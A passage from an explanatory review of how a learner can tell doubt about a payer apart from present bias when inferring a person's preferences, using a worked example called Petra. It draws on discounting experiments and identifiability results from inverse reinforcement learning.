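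Agreement with human judges also doesn't show that either the judges or the model is right about real people. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for later work.

### Adding a hazard

The model can represent Petra's doubts if the state of the world also includes the status of the promise and the payer's daily hazard λ. The promise can be standing, lost or paid, and a lost promise is worth nothing and never comes back. Petra can't see λ. Her belief p(s) then becomes a belief about λ, and it may be wrong.

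The combined model also needs separate numbers for doubt and bias. Let m be the average hazard that Petra expects at the start, with an exponential prior around it, and let k now measure only her present bias. If she waits another day, her expected utility is

EU(p, wait, j) = q(p) × EU(p⁺, a′, j + 1),

where q(p) is the chance she gives the promise of surviving that day, and p⁺ is her belief once it has survived. The lost state adds nothing, and a payment of x euros adds x/(1 + kj).

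Because Petra lowers her estimate of λ as the promise survives, q rises as she waits. After t days it is

(1 + mt)/(1 + m(t + 1)).

With m = 0.02, this is 98.0 percent for the first day and 98.8 percent for the thirty-first. To get the chance of surviving a week, she multiplies seven of these fractions together. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 1/1.14, the same as the hyperbolic curve. Her full discount function on day 0 is therefore

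d(t) = 1/(1 + kt) × 1/(1 + mt).

Only the second factor changes as the days pass. When Petra acts on day 30, the model sets j back to 0 but keeps her updated belief. To represent a payer whose failure she can't see, we only need to change what she observes each day in the model.

Petra doesn't know λ, and the learner doesn't know m. The learner therefore needs its own prior over what Petra might believe, as well as priors over k, α and her utilities.

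This combination of a changing hazard belief with present bias is not taken from a published model, but the hazard part has been fitted to real choices. In *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2014), volunteers played a waiting game for money. A player started with an offer of between 9 and 35 pence and could accept it or wait. Each time the player waited, the offer could stay, rise to 80 pence or disappear. For each of 24 players, the researchers estimated the hazard the player seemed to believe in, their sensitivity to money, and a "precision" parameter that works much like α.

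The estimated hazards averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.26 to 0.58, even though all the players had trained for an hour on the same odds. Perhaps their beliefs differed that much. But the model contained no cost of waiting, which Schwartenbeck and colleagues mention as a possible improvement, so the hazard estimates may also partly reflect plain impatience. The parameter estimates were also correlated with one another, with hazard correlating at 0.61 with precision and 0.66 with sensitivity to money. The researchers take this as a sign that each parameter makes its own contribution, but it could also mean that the fit partly trades one parameter off against another.

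In the same game, doubt can look like impulsiveness. In simulations for *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) found that players accept early if they have low precision or if they expect the offer to disappear. The low-precision players' acceptance times were more scattered, so a learner that watches many games has some chance of telling low precision from doubt. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) had already simulated a longer version of the game in which agents discount the future only because they expect to lose the offer. They warn that fitting a discount parameter to someone's choices can't show which beliefs produced the discounting, and recommend comparing explicit models of those beliefs.

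### Two versions of Petra

Suppose the learner considers only two possibilities. Doubting Petra has m = 0.02 and k = 0, while biased Petra has m = 0 and k = 0.02. Both have a softmax parameter α of 0.5 per euro, so they choose the better of two options 62 percent of the time when it is worth one euro more, and 92 percent of the time when it is worth five euros more.

On day 0, both versions value 110 euros in a week at 96.5, so each takes the 100 with a probability of 85 percent. For the later pair, both value the 100 at 62.5 and the 110 at 63.2, and choose the 110 with a probability of 59 percent. The probability of both answers together is about 50 percent under either explanation, so they leave the learner's prior unchanged, and asking the same questions again on day 0 wouldn't help.

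On day 30 the probabilities are different.

| | Value of 110 in a week | Chance of waiting | Chance of taking the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubting Petra | 101.1 euros | 64% | 36% |
| Biased Petra | 96.5 euros | 15% | 85% |
| Odds from this choice | – | 4.3 to 1 for risk | 2.4 to 1 for bias |

A learner that started with even odds now gives the risk explanation 81 percent if Petra waits, and the bias explanation 70 percent if she takes the 100. Waiting is the stronger evidence because biased Petra rarely does it. Taking the 100 is weaker evidence because doubting Petra is close to indifferent on day 30, so she will quite often take it through noise. A learner that started out thinking bias four times as likely as risk would be at about even odds after seeing her wait once.

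One choice therefore gives the learner little evidence. If Petra went through the same 30 days with a series of payers and treated each as new, the learner would need several rounds to get from even odds to 20 to 1, averaging about five when she is doubtful and about six when she is biased.

These odds depend heavily on α, which the learner also has to estimate.

| α per euro | Waiting favours risk by | Taking the 100 favours bias by |
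|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 2 | about 1,000 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

The day-0 answers have a probability of 81 percent if α is 2 and 30 percent if α is 0.1, so they are evidence about how noisy Petra's choices are, but not about why she is impatient.

The result also depends on which explanations the learner includes. Petra might be half doubtful and half biased, with m and k both 0.01. This version gives her day-0 answers with probability 38 percent instead of 50, because it slightly prefers the 100 in the later pair. On day 30 it takes the 100 with probability 77 percent, so it behaves more like biased Petra than doubting Petra. The learner would need to see choices at other delays and amounts to measure how much doubt and how much bias she has.

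Petra might also doubt the payer but fail to lower her estimate of the risk as the promises survive. On day 30 this Petra values the 110 at 96.5 and chooses as biased Petra does. Suppose the learner starts by giving doubting Petra, biased Petra and this stubborn doubter a probability of one third each. If she takes the 100, the probabilities become 17, 41 and 41 percent. The choice still favours bias over the first kind of doubt by 2.4 to 1, but adding this second plausible kind makes some belief about risk the more likely cause, at 59 percent in total, down from 67 percent before the choice.

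### Inferring the discount function from a switch

Schultheis and colleagues study a narrower version of the inference problem. They assume the learner already knows the rewards and that the person chooses optimally, and they try to recover only the discount function.

The method uses the moments when someone switches from one action to another. The old action was better just before the switch and the new one is better just after, so the two must be equally good at the switch itself. The learner searches for the discount parameters that make the two actions' values as close as possible at each observed switch.

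Petra's case is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose one payer offers her 100 euros now or 110 in a week, and repeats the offer every day while she watches it stay in business. Doubting Petra takes the 100 at first, but her estimate of the hazard falls, and from some day s she prefers to wait. At that point the expected loss over a week exactly offsets the extra ten percent:

7m/(1 + ms) = 0.1, which gives m = 1/(70 − s).

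If she changes on day 20, then m = 0.02. A gamma prior has two parameters, so the learner would need at least one more such change from a different offer.

Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a person with a steady income decides whether to spend it or save it at a changing interest rate, and everything may end without warning. Spending is better early on, when the risk of an early end may be high, and saving becomes better as the person survives. In the other, a person moves along a line towards a small reward nearby or a large one further away. The researchers simulated the times of the changes using known parameters and added random errors. Their search mostly led back towards those parameters.

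That tests the computation more than the psychology, because the same model was used to produce the data and to explain it. The model also includes only the risk explanation. Its agent divides every later survival probability by the probability of having survived so far, just as doubting Petra does. Biased Petra would value the 110 at 96.5 every day, so the method would have no change to use. If she did change, perhaps because her rent was no longer due, the method would attribute the change to a belief about hazard.

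### Later models of belief and bias

Much of the later work also lets one part of the model of a person vary while holding another fixed. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) infer a forager's internal model of an uncertain environment from how it searches for food. They explain odd behaviour by what the forager believes. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) instead explains it by how people choose, modelling their choices as the outcome of a fast, automatic system and a slower, deliberate one. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can infer the wrong goals for such people, but an adapted algorithm recovers the right ones.

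A short planning horizon is another possible cause of impatience. Someone who looks only a few steps ahead neglects later rewards even if they don't dislike delay or doubt that the rewards will come. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers a reward function together with a planning depth that changes with the situation. It used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Its method correctly predicted 65 percent of actions in the first task and 72 percent in the second, compared with 55 and 63 percent for a standard method. The inferred depths also correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness. But in the driving task the depths covered only 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, and it isn't clear how relevant they are to waiting a week for money.

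Abels and colleagues give short planning and discounting separate parameters in their model of how language models play cooperation games. The discounting parameter reduces the weight of later consequences in every decision, and the planning parameter is the chance that the player ignores them entirely in a given decision. They estimate these together with preferences, random lapses and a tendency to repeat earlier actions. The joint model predicted new choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning. However, they specify what the player expects its partner to do instead of inferring it. If a player takes what it can get because it expects the partner to defect, the model can only represent this as a preference or a planning limit. A learner that has a bias parameter for Petra but no hazard parameter has the same problem.

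Even if a model includes the right bias, the observed choices may not reveal it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to overlook or notice certain objects, such as ice, traffic cones and parked cars. A driver who overlooks ice plans as if the road were dry, so the bias acts like a false belief. The researchers tried to recover each driver's tendencies from 125 drives. They did best with cones, which carry a small penalty for being hit, and worse with parked cars, where the penalty is so large that drivers notice parked cars almost regardless of their bias.

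Large stakes would hide Petra's bias in the same way. If the later payment were 200 euros instead of 110, biased Petra would value it at 175 on day 30 and wait, as doubting Petra does, so the learner would find out almost nothing from her choice, however good its model.

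## Choices and experiments that separate risk beliefs from present bias

Doubting Petra and biased Petra give the same answers on day 0, so a learner can tell them apart only by seeing them choose at another time or under other conditions. It could ask again on day 30, guarantee the later payment, or offer to take the 100-euro option away. Economists and psychologists have tried versions of these tests on real people, but the results are less clear than in Petra's case, mostly because people have other reasons to change their minds.

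### Asking on two dates

Suppose a learner asks Petra three times for the smallest later payment she would accept in place of 100 euros:

- A: on day 0, with the 100 due that day and the later payment due on day 7
- B: on day 0, with the 100 due on day 30 and the later payment due on day 37
- C: on day 30, with the same two payment dates as in B

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) uses three amounts like these to separate three properties that people often confuse. Choices are stationary if, on a given day, adding the same delay to both payments doesn't change them (A = B). They are time consistent if plans for fixed dates don't change (B = C). They are time invariant if the calendar date of the question doesn't matter (A = C). Any two of these equations imply the third. Researchers who measure only A and B have to assume time invariance before they can conclude anything about whether plans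 change.

Doubting Petra is not time invariant, because by day 30 she has learned something about the payer. The table gives her answers in euros, alongside those of biased Petra and a third person who has neither doubts nor bias but is short of cash on day 30. The third person's numbers are invented.

| | A | B | C | Properties that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubting Petra | 114.0 | 108.8 | 108.8 | Stationarity, time invariance |
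| Biased Petra | 114.0 | 108.8 | 114.0 | Stationarity, time consistency |
| Short of cash on day 30 | 102.0 | 102.0 | 112.0 | Time consistency, time invariance |

Halevy ran the experiment with first-year economics students in Vancouver during tutorials they already had to attend, so collecting a later payment took no extra trouble. The students chose between 100 dollars and amounts from 99 to 110 dollars paid a week later, once with the 100 due immediately and once with it due in four weeks. Four weeks later they chose again.

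Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 48 percent gave exactly the same answer to B and C, and 60 percent came within a dollar. Halevy describes at least half as time consistent. Of the 61 whose answers differed, 25 were stationary, or about half if one-dollar differences are ignored. An experiment that questioned these stationary students only on the first day would have missed their inconsistency. Among the 61, 37 grew more impatient as the money came closer and 24 grew more patient, a split within the range of chance.

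Neither version of Petra was common. In the main experiment and a follow-up with 59 students, 9 of the 176 students showed doubting Petra's pattern and 8 showed biased Petra's. Another 9 showed the mirror image of doubting Petra's pattern, and 10 showed the mirror image of biased Petra's. Halevy suggests that some students expected to miss tutorials near the end of term, which would explain the mirror image of doubting Petra's pattern, but careless answers could produce all four patterns. These counts are too small to show which explanation is more common. The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting doubt, because Halevy had designed it to make students trust that they would get their money.

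Twenty-five students refused to wait a week even for 110 dollars on at least one of the two dates, as Petra does on day 0. Someone with a strong present bias should refuse on both dates, but only 4 of the 25 gave time-invariant answers. Halevy attributes many of the others' answers to a shortage of cash on one date.

A field experiment in rural Nigeria supports this idea. In *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, Janssens, Kramer and Swart asked 240 people to divide ten vouchers between an earlier and a later date, and repeated the question two months later. A present-biased person should violate both time consistency and stationarity. About 43 percent of participants violated time consistency, but only 24 percent violated both. For nearly half of those who violated both, one violation was in the direction of present bias and the other was in the opposite direction. So at most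 about one person in eight behaved like biased Petra. People who violated only time consistency had less access to informal credit and had lost more wealth between the two rounds.

The earliest vouchers in Nigeria were due the day after each choice. Experimenters often add a short delay like this so that people have to trust them for both the earlier and the later payment. The delay makes doubts about being paid less of a problem, but it also removes the immediate reward that is supposed to trigger present bias.

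Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024) analysed the choices of 413 adults in Denmark in 2009, and of 182 of them again in 2010, in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*. The 2009 choices gave a discount rate of 10.9 percent a year and an average β of 1.002, which shows no sign of present bias. By 2010 the discount rate had fallen to 7.5 percent and β was 0.989. Harrison and colleagues conclude that Danes are dynamically inconsistent, but the participants were more patient a year later, which is the opposite of what biased Petra does.

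Many people in all three countries changed their minds for reasons other than present bias or doubt about the payer. To interpret Petra's choice to take the 100 on day 30, a learner needs data on her bank balance as well as her plan.

### When new information arrives

By day 30 Petra may know things she didn't know on day 0. Her rent may have gone up, or she may have read that the payer is laying off staff. Either could make the 100 euros the right choice, whatever she had planned.

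*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) works out what researchers can prove from a broken plan when people may have received new information since making it. One of its examples is a 1998 study in which Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week. About half chose a healthy one. A week later, the researchers unexpectedly let everyone choose again, and only about 20 percent chose the healthy snack.

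Strack and Taubinsky show that perfectly consistent people could have produced these figures. Suppose that on four days out of five people prefer the unhealthy snack by one unit of satisfaction. On the fifth day they have overeaten, and prefer the healthy snack by five units. Someone who doesn't know which kind of day it will be should choose the healthy snack in advance, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38 percent of people don't know and the other 62 percent do, the share choosing the healthy snack in advance is

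0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.50.

On the day, only the 20 percent who have overeaten choose the healthy option. Everyone who switches goes from the healthy option to the unhealthy one, as a present-biased person would.

This works because choices made on the day reveal how often people prefer each option, but not how strongly. Suppose Petra plans to wait for the 110 but on day 30 takes the 100 a fraction f of the time. Let a be the average advantage of the 100 on those occasions, and b the average advantage of the 110 on the others. Her plan was right if

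f × a < (1 − f) × b.

For any f below 1, some value of b is large enough. The theorem extends this to choices among many options along a line, such as how much work to leave for tomorrow, if the person has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. If the observer knows the person's full ranking in advance, the data can rule out a time-consistent person only if there are two options whose order the person always reverses later. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of this kind whose data contain such a reversal.

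A probabilistic learner doesn't need to rule anything out, so the theorem is less of a problem for it than for an economist looking for a proof. If Petra plans to wait on a hundred occasions but takes the 100 on 99 of them, she could be consistent only if the remaining occasion mattered more than 99 times as much as a typical other occasion. A reasonable prior would make that very unlikely.

In less extreme cases, though, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Strack and Taubinsky consider someone who plans to split a job evenly between two days but, when the first day comes, does only 45 percent of it on average. The usual assumption about how people learn of their future workload gives a β of 0.82. Other assumptions fit the same data exactly and give values from 0.56 to 1.53, even with the same disutility of effort. A learner would find present bias or its opposite depending on what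 its designers assumed about when people receive news.

It helps to measure how strongly people prefer each option. In an example from Strack and Taubinsky, a person says in advance that she would give up 1 dollar of later money to get a healthy snack instead of an unhealthy one. On the day, she would give up 1 dollar for the unhealthy snack 80 percent of the time and 5 dollars for the healthy one 20 percent of the time. On average, she values the healthy snack at 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.20 dollars more than the unhealthy one. That is less than the dollar she named in advance, so she is inconsistent. The calculation assumes that later money is worth the same to her whether or not she has overeaten.

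The same method would work on Petra. Suppose she says how much of next year's salary she would give up to get the 110 instead of the 100. Doubting Petra says 0.72 euros on day 0. On day 30 she says 1.15 euros if both promises still stand and zero if they have failed. On day 0 she thought there was a 62.5 percent chance that they would still stand, so the average of her day-30 answers, weighted by those chances, is also 0.72 euros. Biased Petra would give up some salary on day 0 to get the 110, but on day 30 she would give up some to get the 100.

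The averages could also reveal a false belief. If the Petra who doubts the payer is too pessimistic, and the payer is certain to pay, her average answer rises from 0.72 to 1.15, whereas present bias makes it fall.

A plan may have been sensible even if the person breaks it in every case an observer records. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, rewards can arrive early, and a rational person may plan to wait but then abandon that plan whenever neither reward has come early. An observer who looks only at cases where the rewards are still pending on day 30 would see only broken plans, because the records leave out the early arrivals that made waiting a good idea.

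### Guaranteeing the later payment

A learner can tell the two versions of Petra apart on day 0, without waiting 30 days, by offering her 100 euros today or 110 in a week, with a bank guaranteeing the later payment. If she trusts the bank completely, doubting Petra now waits, while biased Petra still takes the 100.

With the same softmax noise as before (α = 0.5 per euro), doubting Petra waits more than 99 percent of the time, and biased Petra waits 15 percent of the time. Waiting favours the risk explanation by 6.7 to 1, and taking the 100 euros favours the bias explanation by about 127 to 1. When the learner asked again on day 30, the corresponding ratios were only 4.3 to 1 and 2.4 to 1.

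The guarantee also separates biased Petra from the stubborn doubter, because the doubter waits if she has a guarantee she believes. Asking again on day 30 can't separate the two.

A learner can even measure a mixture of doubt and bias this way. With m for the average daily hazard Petra expects and k for her present bias, the smallest payment she would accept in a week is

100 × (1 + 7k) × (1 + 7m) without the guarantee, and 100 × (1 + 7k) with it.

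If m and k are both 0.01, these amounts are 114.5 and 107 euros. The second amount gives k, and the ratio of the first to the second gives m. This assumes that Petra is risk-neutral and that the guarantee changes only the risk, but a real guarantee might also make the money easier to collect or make her wonder why the payer needs one.

The main difficulty is that Petra may not believe the guarantee. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that doubting Petra ignores it and chooses as she did without it. Taking the 100 then favours the bias explanation by only about 9 to 1, down from 127 to 1. The learner can fix this by asking her how safe she thinks the guaranteed payment is, but it then relies on her stated beliefs as well as her choices.

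In Harrison and colleagues' Danish study, anyone due a later payment received a written confirmation from Copenhagen Business School that the money was reserved in an account at the country's largest bank. This may be why the 2009 answers showed no present bias, since participants had little reason to doubt they would be paid, and such doubt can look like present bias. But nobody made the same choices without the confirmation, so the study can't show how much difference it made.

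Halevy's main experiment varied trust a little by running two waves a week apart in each tutorial group. Before making any choices, students in the second wave saw members of the first collect their money. Average patience hardly differed between the waves. Either the students already trusted the experimenter, or seeing a few classmates get paid wasn't enough to change their minds.

People who wait once they have a guarantee may believe the risk is high, or they may believe it is small but give extra weight to certainty. The guarantee helps in both cases, so an assistant may not need to distinguish them, but a learner meant to infer Petra's beliefs does, because it would otherwise infer a hazard several times too high.

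### Adding risk to both payments

Other experiments do the opposite and make the immediate payment risky too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Petra gets whichever payment she chooses. For doubting Petra, this halves the value of both options, so she compares 50 euros with 48.2 and still takes the sooner one. Biased Petra does too, because the coin toss doesn't change which option either prefers if both maximise expected utility.

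The coin toss does change the choice of the Petra who takes 10 percent off the value of anything uncertain and thinks the daily risk is 0.5 percent. She takes the 100 now when there is no coin toss, but the toss makes both payments uncertain, so she compares 45.0 with 47.8 and waits.

Real people have tended to behave like this last Petra. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2024) reviews a 1995 experiment in which Keren and Roelofsma asked people to choose between a sum of money immediately and ten percent more in four weeks. When both payments were certain, 82 percent chose the immediate one, but only 39 percent did when each had a 50 percent chance of being paid. The risk made little difference when both payments were delayed by another 26 weeks, with 37 percent choosing the sooner payment when it was certain and 33 percent when it wasn't.

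Softmax noise can't easily explain the drop from 82 to 39 percent. Halving the stakes moves a noisy chooser closer to a 50-50 split but doesn't make them favour the other option. But the amounts were hypothetical, as they were in a later study by Weber and Chapman that found the same thing.

In these results, impatience seems to disappear once the present is no longer safer than the future. Doubt alone doesn't explain this, because the doubting Petra would still be impatient. The results support the idea that people give extra weight to certainty, which may make even a slight doubt look like a strong preference for the present. They don't show how large people's doubts are, or that most impatience comes from doubt.

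*Willingness to Pay to Reduce Future Risk* reports an experiment that separates risk from delay more directly. Participants said how much they would pay to exchange a risky lottery for a safe one, to be played immediately, in eight weeks or in 25 weeks. In other sessions, the experimenters replaced the weeks with a fixed chance in each period that the game would stop, so nobody had to wait. The experimenters found present bias in both kinds of session, which suggests that apparent present bias can arise without any delay. Someone who maximises expected utility would discount exponentially when facing a known, constant chance of stopping, so here too the likely cause is how people weigh risk rather than what they believe about it.

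Reddinger studied choices about work instead of money. Workers from an online marketplace had to count the zeros in strings of digits. On a Monday they divided about 360 of these tasks between that Wednesday and the following one, and on the first Wednesday, with work due that day, they divided them again. Their pay didn't depend on how they divided the tasks, so doubts about being paid gave them little reason to change their minds.

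In the usual version of this experiment, people make many choices and the experimenter picks one at random to carry out. Reddinger varied the probability that a given choice on the Wednesday would be carried out. The table gives the estimates of β for the four groups. A lower β means more present bias.

| Chance that the Wednesday choice counts | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01 |
| 20% | 0.92 |
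| 50% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.58 |

Present bias was absent in the usual version and strong when the choice was certain to count. Reddinger concludes that risk weakens present bias, but it isn't clear that certainty itself is responsible. If it were, present bias should change most as the probability that a choice counts rises from 50 to 100 percent. That difference could be due to chance, and the largest change is between 20 and 50 percent. Perhaps people feel less tempted by, or think less about, a choice that probably won't matter. The groups also differed in how many choices could count, which may have had its own effect.

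Whatever the cause, this is a problem for experiments that carry out only a few of the choices people make. In Halevy's main experiment, each choice about 100 dollars had less than a one percent chance of being carried out. If Reddinger's result carries over to money, this may be part of why Halevy found little present bias. A learner that observes real decisions has an advantage here, because each of those decisions takes effect.

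### Offering to remove the early option

If Petra pays someone to remove the 100-euro option, that looks like good evidence of present bias. If she doubted the payer, she would have a reason to keep the option, because she would want the 100 euros if bad news about the payer arrived before day 30.

Some evidence links commitment to present bias. Halevy mentions a study in the Philippines by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in which people whose answers to hypothetical questions showed present bias were more likely to open a savings account that restricted their withdrawals. But whether someone chooses commitment is only weak evidence of whether they have present bias.

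Someone who doesn't want a commitment may still be present-biased. Naive Petra sees no need for one, and sophisticated Petra would gain only about 0.7 euros from it, so a small chance of needing cash on day 30 could lead her to decline. *Choice reversal without temptation* (Casari and Dragone, 2015) reports an experiment run over several dates in which people often reversed their choices but wanted flexibility.

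People also choose commitments that can't help their self-control. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 gym members a choice between 80 dollars with no conditions and 80 dollars only if they went to the gym often enough over four weeks. The second offer can never pay more than the first, so the only reason to choose it is the pressure to exercise. Between 32 and 64 percent of members chose it, depending on the number of visits required.

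Carrera and colleagues then offered a similar contract that paid only if members went to the gym less often than a set number of times, and between 27 and 34 percent chose it. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Few people need help going to the gym less, and the researchers think many people misjudged what the contracts were worth to them.

Members who chose the contracts had no more present bias, by the researchers' separate estimates, than members who didn't. The researchers also told some members how often they had really been to the gym, and that members tend to overestimate their future visits. Those members became more aware of their present bias but less likely to choose a contract, perhaps because they realised they would probably miss the target and lose the 80 dollars. So a learner can't assume that the people who most want a commitment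 have the most bias, or even that they understand their bias best.

Choosing a commitment also doesn't show that it will work. In the field experiment described in *When Commitment Fails*, people on low incomes chose their own savings plans and penalties for missing payments, and 55 percent defaulted and lost money.

Carrera and colleagues used a better measure, based on how much people would pay for a reward for each gym visit. If a time-consistent person expects to go eight times, a small increase in the reward per visit should be worth eight times that increase to them. Anyone who would pay more than that must also value the extra visits that the reward will cause. On average, members valued getting themselves to go once more at between $1.78 and $3.00. Mistakes in individual answers matter less here because they tend to cancel in the average, whereas someone who accepts a contract by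 mistake is still counted as wanting it. But like any measure of demand, this one detects only the present bias that people know they have.

For Petra, the learner should also look at whom the commitment binds. If she asks the payer to put the money in a third party's hands, she is protecting herself against the payer, as doubting Petra would. If she asks the payer to refuse her the 100 on day 30, she is protecting herself against her own later choice. Some commitments, such as a locked savings account at a trusted bank, protect her against both, so choosing one is evidence of either doubt or bias.

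The table sets out what each version of Petra does in these tests, leaving noise aside.

| Test | Doubting Petra | Biased Petra | What can mislead the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again on day 30, same payer | Waits | Takes the 100 | A shortage of cash, news about the payer, a chance of early payment, or doubts that she fails to update |
| Compare the price she puts on waiting on days 0 and 30 | Same on average | Falls | False beliefs about the risk, or money that is worth more to her on some days |
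| Guarantee the payment in a week | Waits | Takes the 100 | Distrust of the guarantee, or extra weight on certainty |
| Add the same risk to both payments on day 0 | Takes the 100 | Takes the 100 | A switch to waiting suggests extra weight on certainty, not doubt or bias alone |
| Offer to remove the 100-euro option | Declines | Accepts if sophisticated, declines if naive | A wish for flexibility, or a misjudgment of the offer |

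## What cannot be identified from behaviour alone

All of these tests depend on assumptions about Petra that her choices don't confirm. A guarantee separates doubt from bias only if she believes it, and asking her again on day 30 does so only if she has updated her estimate of the risk. With more data, a learner could measure her behaviour more precisely, but it still couldn't confirm these assumptions. Economists say that data identify a quantity if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it uniquely. Without assumptions about Petra's wants or beliefs, her ordinary choices don't identify her present bias.

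### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) gave a very general version of this argument in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the policy, meaning what the person does in each situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. So a learner that allows for every possible kind of irrationality learns nothing about what people want, even if it has seen everything they would ever do.

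Armstrong and Mindermann show why the learner can't just choose the simplest explanation of Petra's choices. They use explanations that nobody would accept, but that each predict every choice she makes. One is that Petra is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does. Another is that she always picks the worst option by her own standards, and wants above all not to do what she does. A third is that she wants nothing and acts on reflexes.

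Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward function. For each of these absurd explanations, the program needs only a description of Petra's behaviour and a few extra lines. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function produces a full description of her behaviour.

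The true explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes, and her behaviour doesn't contain that information. This last step is less rigorous than the rest, because nobody can write out the true explanation of a person and measure its length. But even if it were just as short, the learner would have no reason to prefer it on grounds of simplicity.

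The argument is weaker against a learner that considers only a few kinds of planner. The learner that Evans and colleagues built can't infer that Petra wants nothing, because they left that possibility out. That choice was a judgment about what human irrationality is like. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and point out that it can't be learned from observation alone.

In this scheme, Petra's doubt and her present bias are both part of the planner, since both affect how she gets from wanting money to taking the 100 euros. A learner could therefore infer exactly what she wants and still not determine whether she is doubtful or biased.

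### More unknowns than equations

Most economic models rule out strange planners by assuming that people choose rationally apart from softmax noise. Rawat and Rust show that even this assumption leaves too many unknowns to identify from behaviour. In their framework, a person has a reward for each action in each state, beliefs about which state each action will lead to, and one exponential discount factor. The observer sees only how often the person takes each action in each state.

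Suppose there are ten states and two actions. Ten choice probabilities then describe the person's behaviour completely. Even if the observer knows the reward for one action in each state, the other ten rewards and the discount factor are unknown. So are the person's beliefs about which of the ten states will come next after each of the 20 combinations of state and action. Those beliefs consist of 200 probabilities, of which 180 can vary freely because each set of ten must add up to one. The observer therefore has ten equations and 191 unknowns, and present bias would add another unknown.

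A person's choice probabilities determine how much better one action is than another in a given state, counting everything the person expects to follow, but not how much of that difference comes from the immediate reward. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, which is much like saying that people want to do exactly what they do.

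Suppose a learner uses this method on doubting Petra. She takes 100 euros today over 110 in a week 85 percent of the time. The learner assigns a reward of −0.16 to taking the money and −1.90 to waiting, which reproduces the 85 percent exactly. If a bank she trusts then guarantees the later payment, the learner still predicts that she will take the 100 euros 85 percent of the time, because it has attached the rewards to the actions themselves. With the guarantee, she actually takes the 100 euros less than one percent of the time.

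Many less extreme reward functions have the same problem. An observer can add a bonus for reaching a state and subtract a matching amount for leaving it, and behaviour stays the same because the two cancel out. But the right amounts depend on how likely each action is to lead to each state. If those probabilities change, the adjustments may no longer cancel, and reward functions that fitted equally well can lead to different predictions. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new situations are still the same for every reward function that fits.

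Economists usually get a unique answer by assuming rational expectations, meaning people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They often also assume a value for the discount factor and for the reward of one action in each state. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit the data perfectly even though its other reward estimates are also wrong.

Behaviour alone doesn't show why people's choices are noisy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the economists' model, in which people have good reasons the observer can't see, produces the same data as a model in which people value randomness in their own choices.

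### Two people at the gym

Even if we give the learner the environment's dynamics, the noise level of the person's choices, and the person's exact discount function, it may be unable to infer what the person would want without hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* for naive and sophisticated people, and for people they call resolute, who make the plan that looks best at the start and stick to it even when it no longer appeals to them.

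In their example, someone can buy a gym membership, exercise one step later, and enjoy the benefits one step after that. These have rewards of −1, −16 and 30. Going home instead has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. With the discount function 1/(1 + t), the value of the whole plan at the start is

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

After buying the membership, the value of going on to exercise is

−16 + 30/2 = −1.

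A resolute person buys a gym membership and exercises. A naive person buys it but goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated person predicts that they would go home too, so they don't buy it.

Skalse and Abate's theorems imply that someone with different wants could behave the same way as the naive person. One example is a second naive person who likes having a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it.

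| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Advantage of buying over going home, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of exercising over going home, after buying | −1 | −1 |
| Total from buying and exercising, without discounting | 13 | 0 |
| Total from buying and going home, without discounting | −1 | 1 |

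With the same softmax noise, these two people take each action with exactly the same probability. But without discounting, the first should exercise and the second should buy the membership and go home.

This problem also arises in ordinary cases. Skalse and Abate consider environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps and the person can influence which states they reach. For any reward function in such an environment, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best plan under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the person's discount function and the exponential one give the same weight to a reward one step away.

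The theorem guarantees that another reward function exists, but that function may not be plausible. Few people join a gym because they like owning a membership, so a learner with a sensible prior would assign a much higher probability to the first person. That conclusion would come entirely from the prior, though, and watching either person for another year wouldn't change the odds. The learner could rule out the second person if it were given the information that the later benefits were worth 30.

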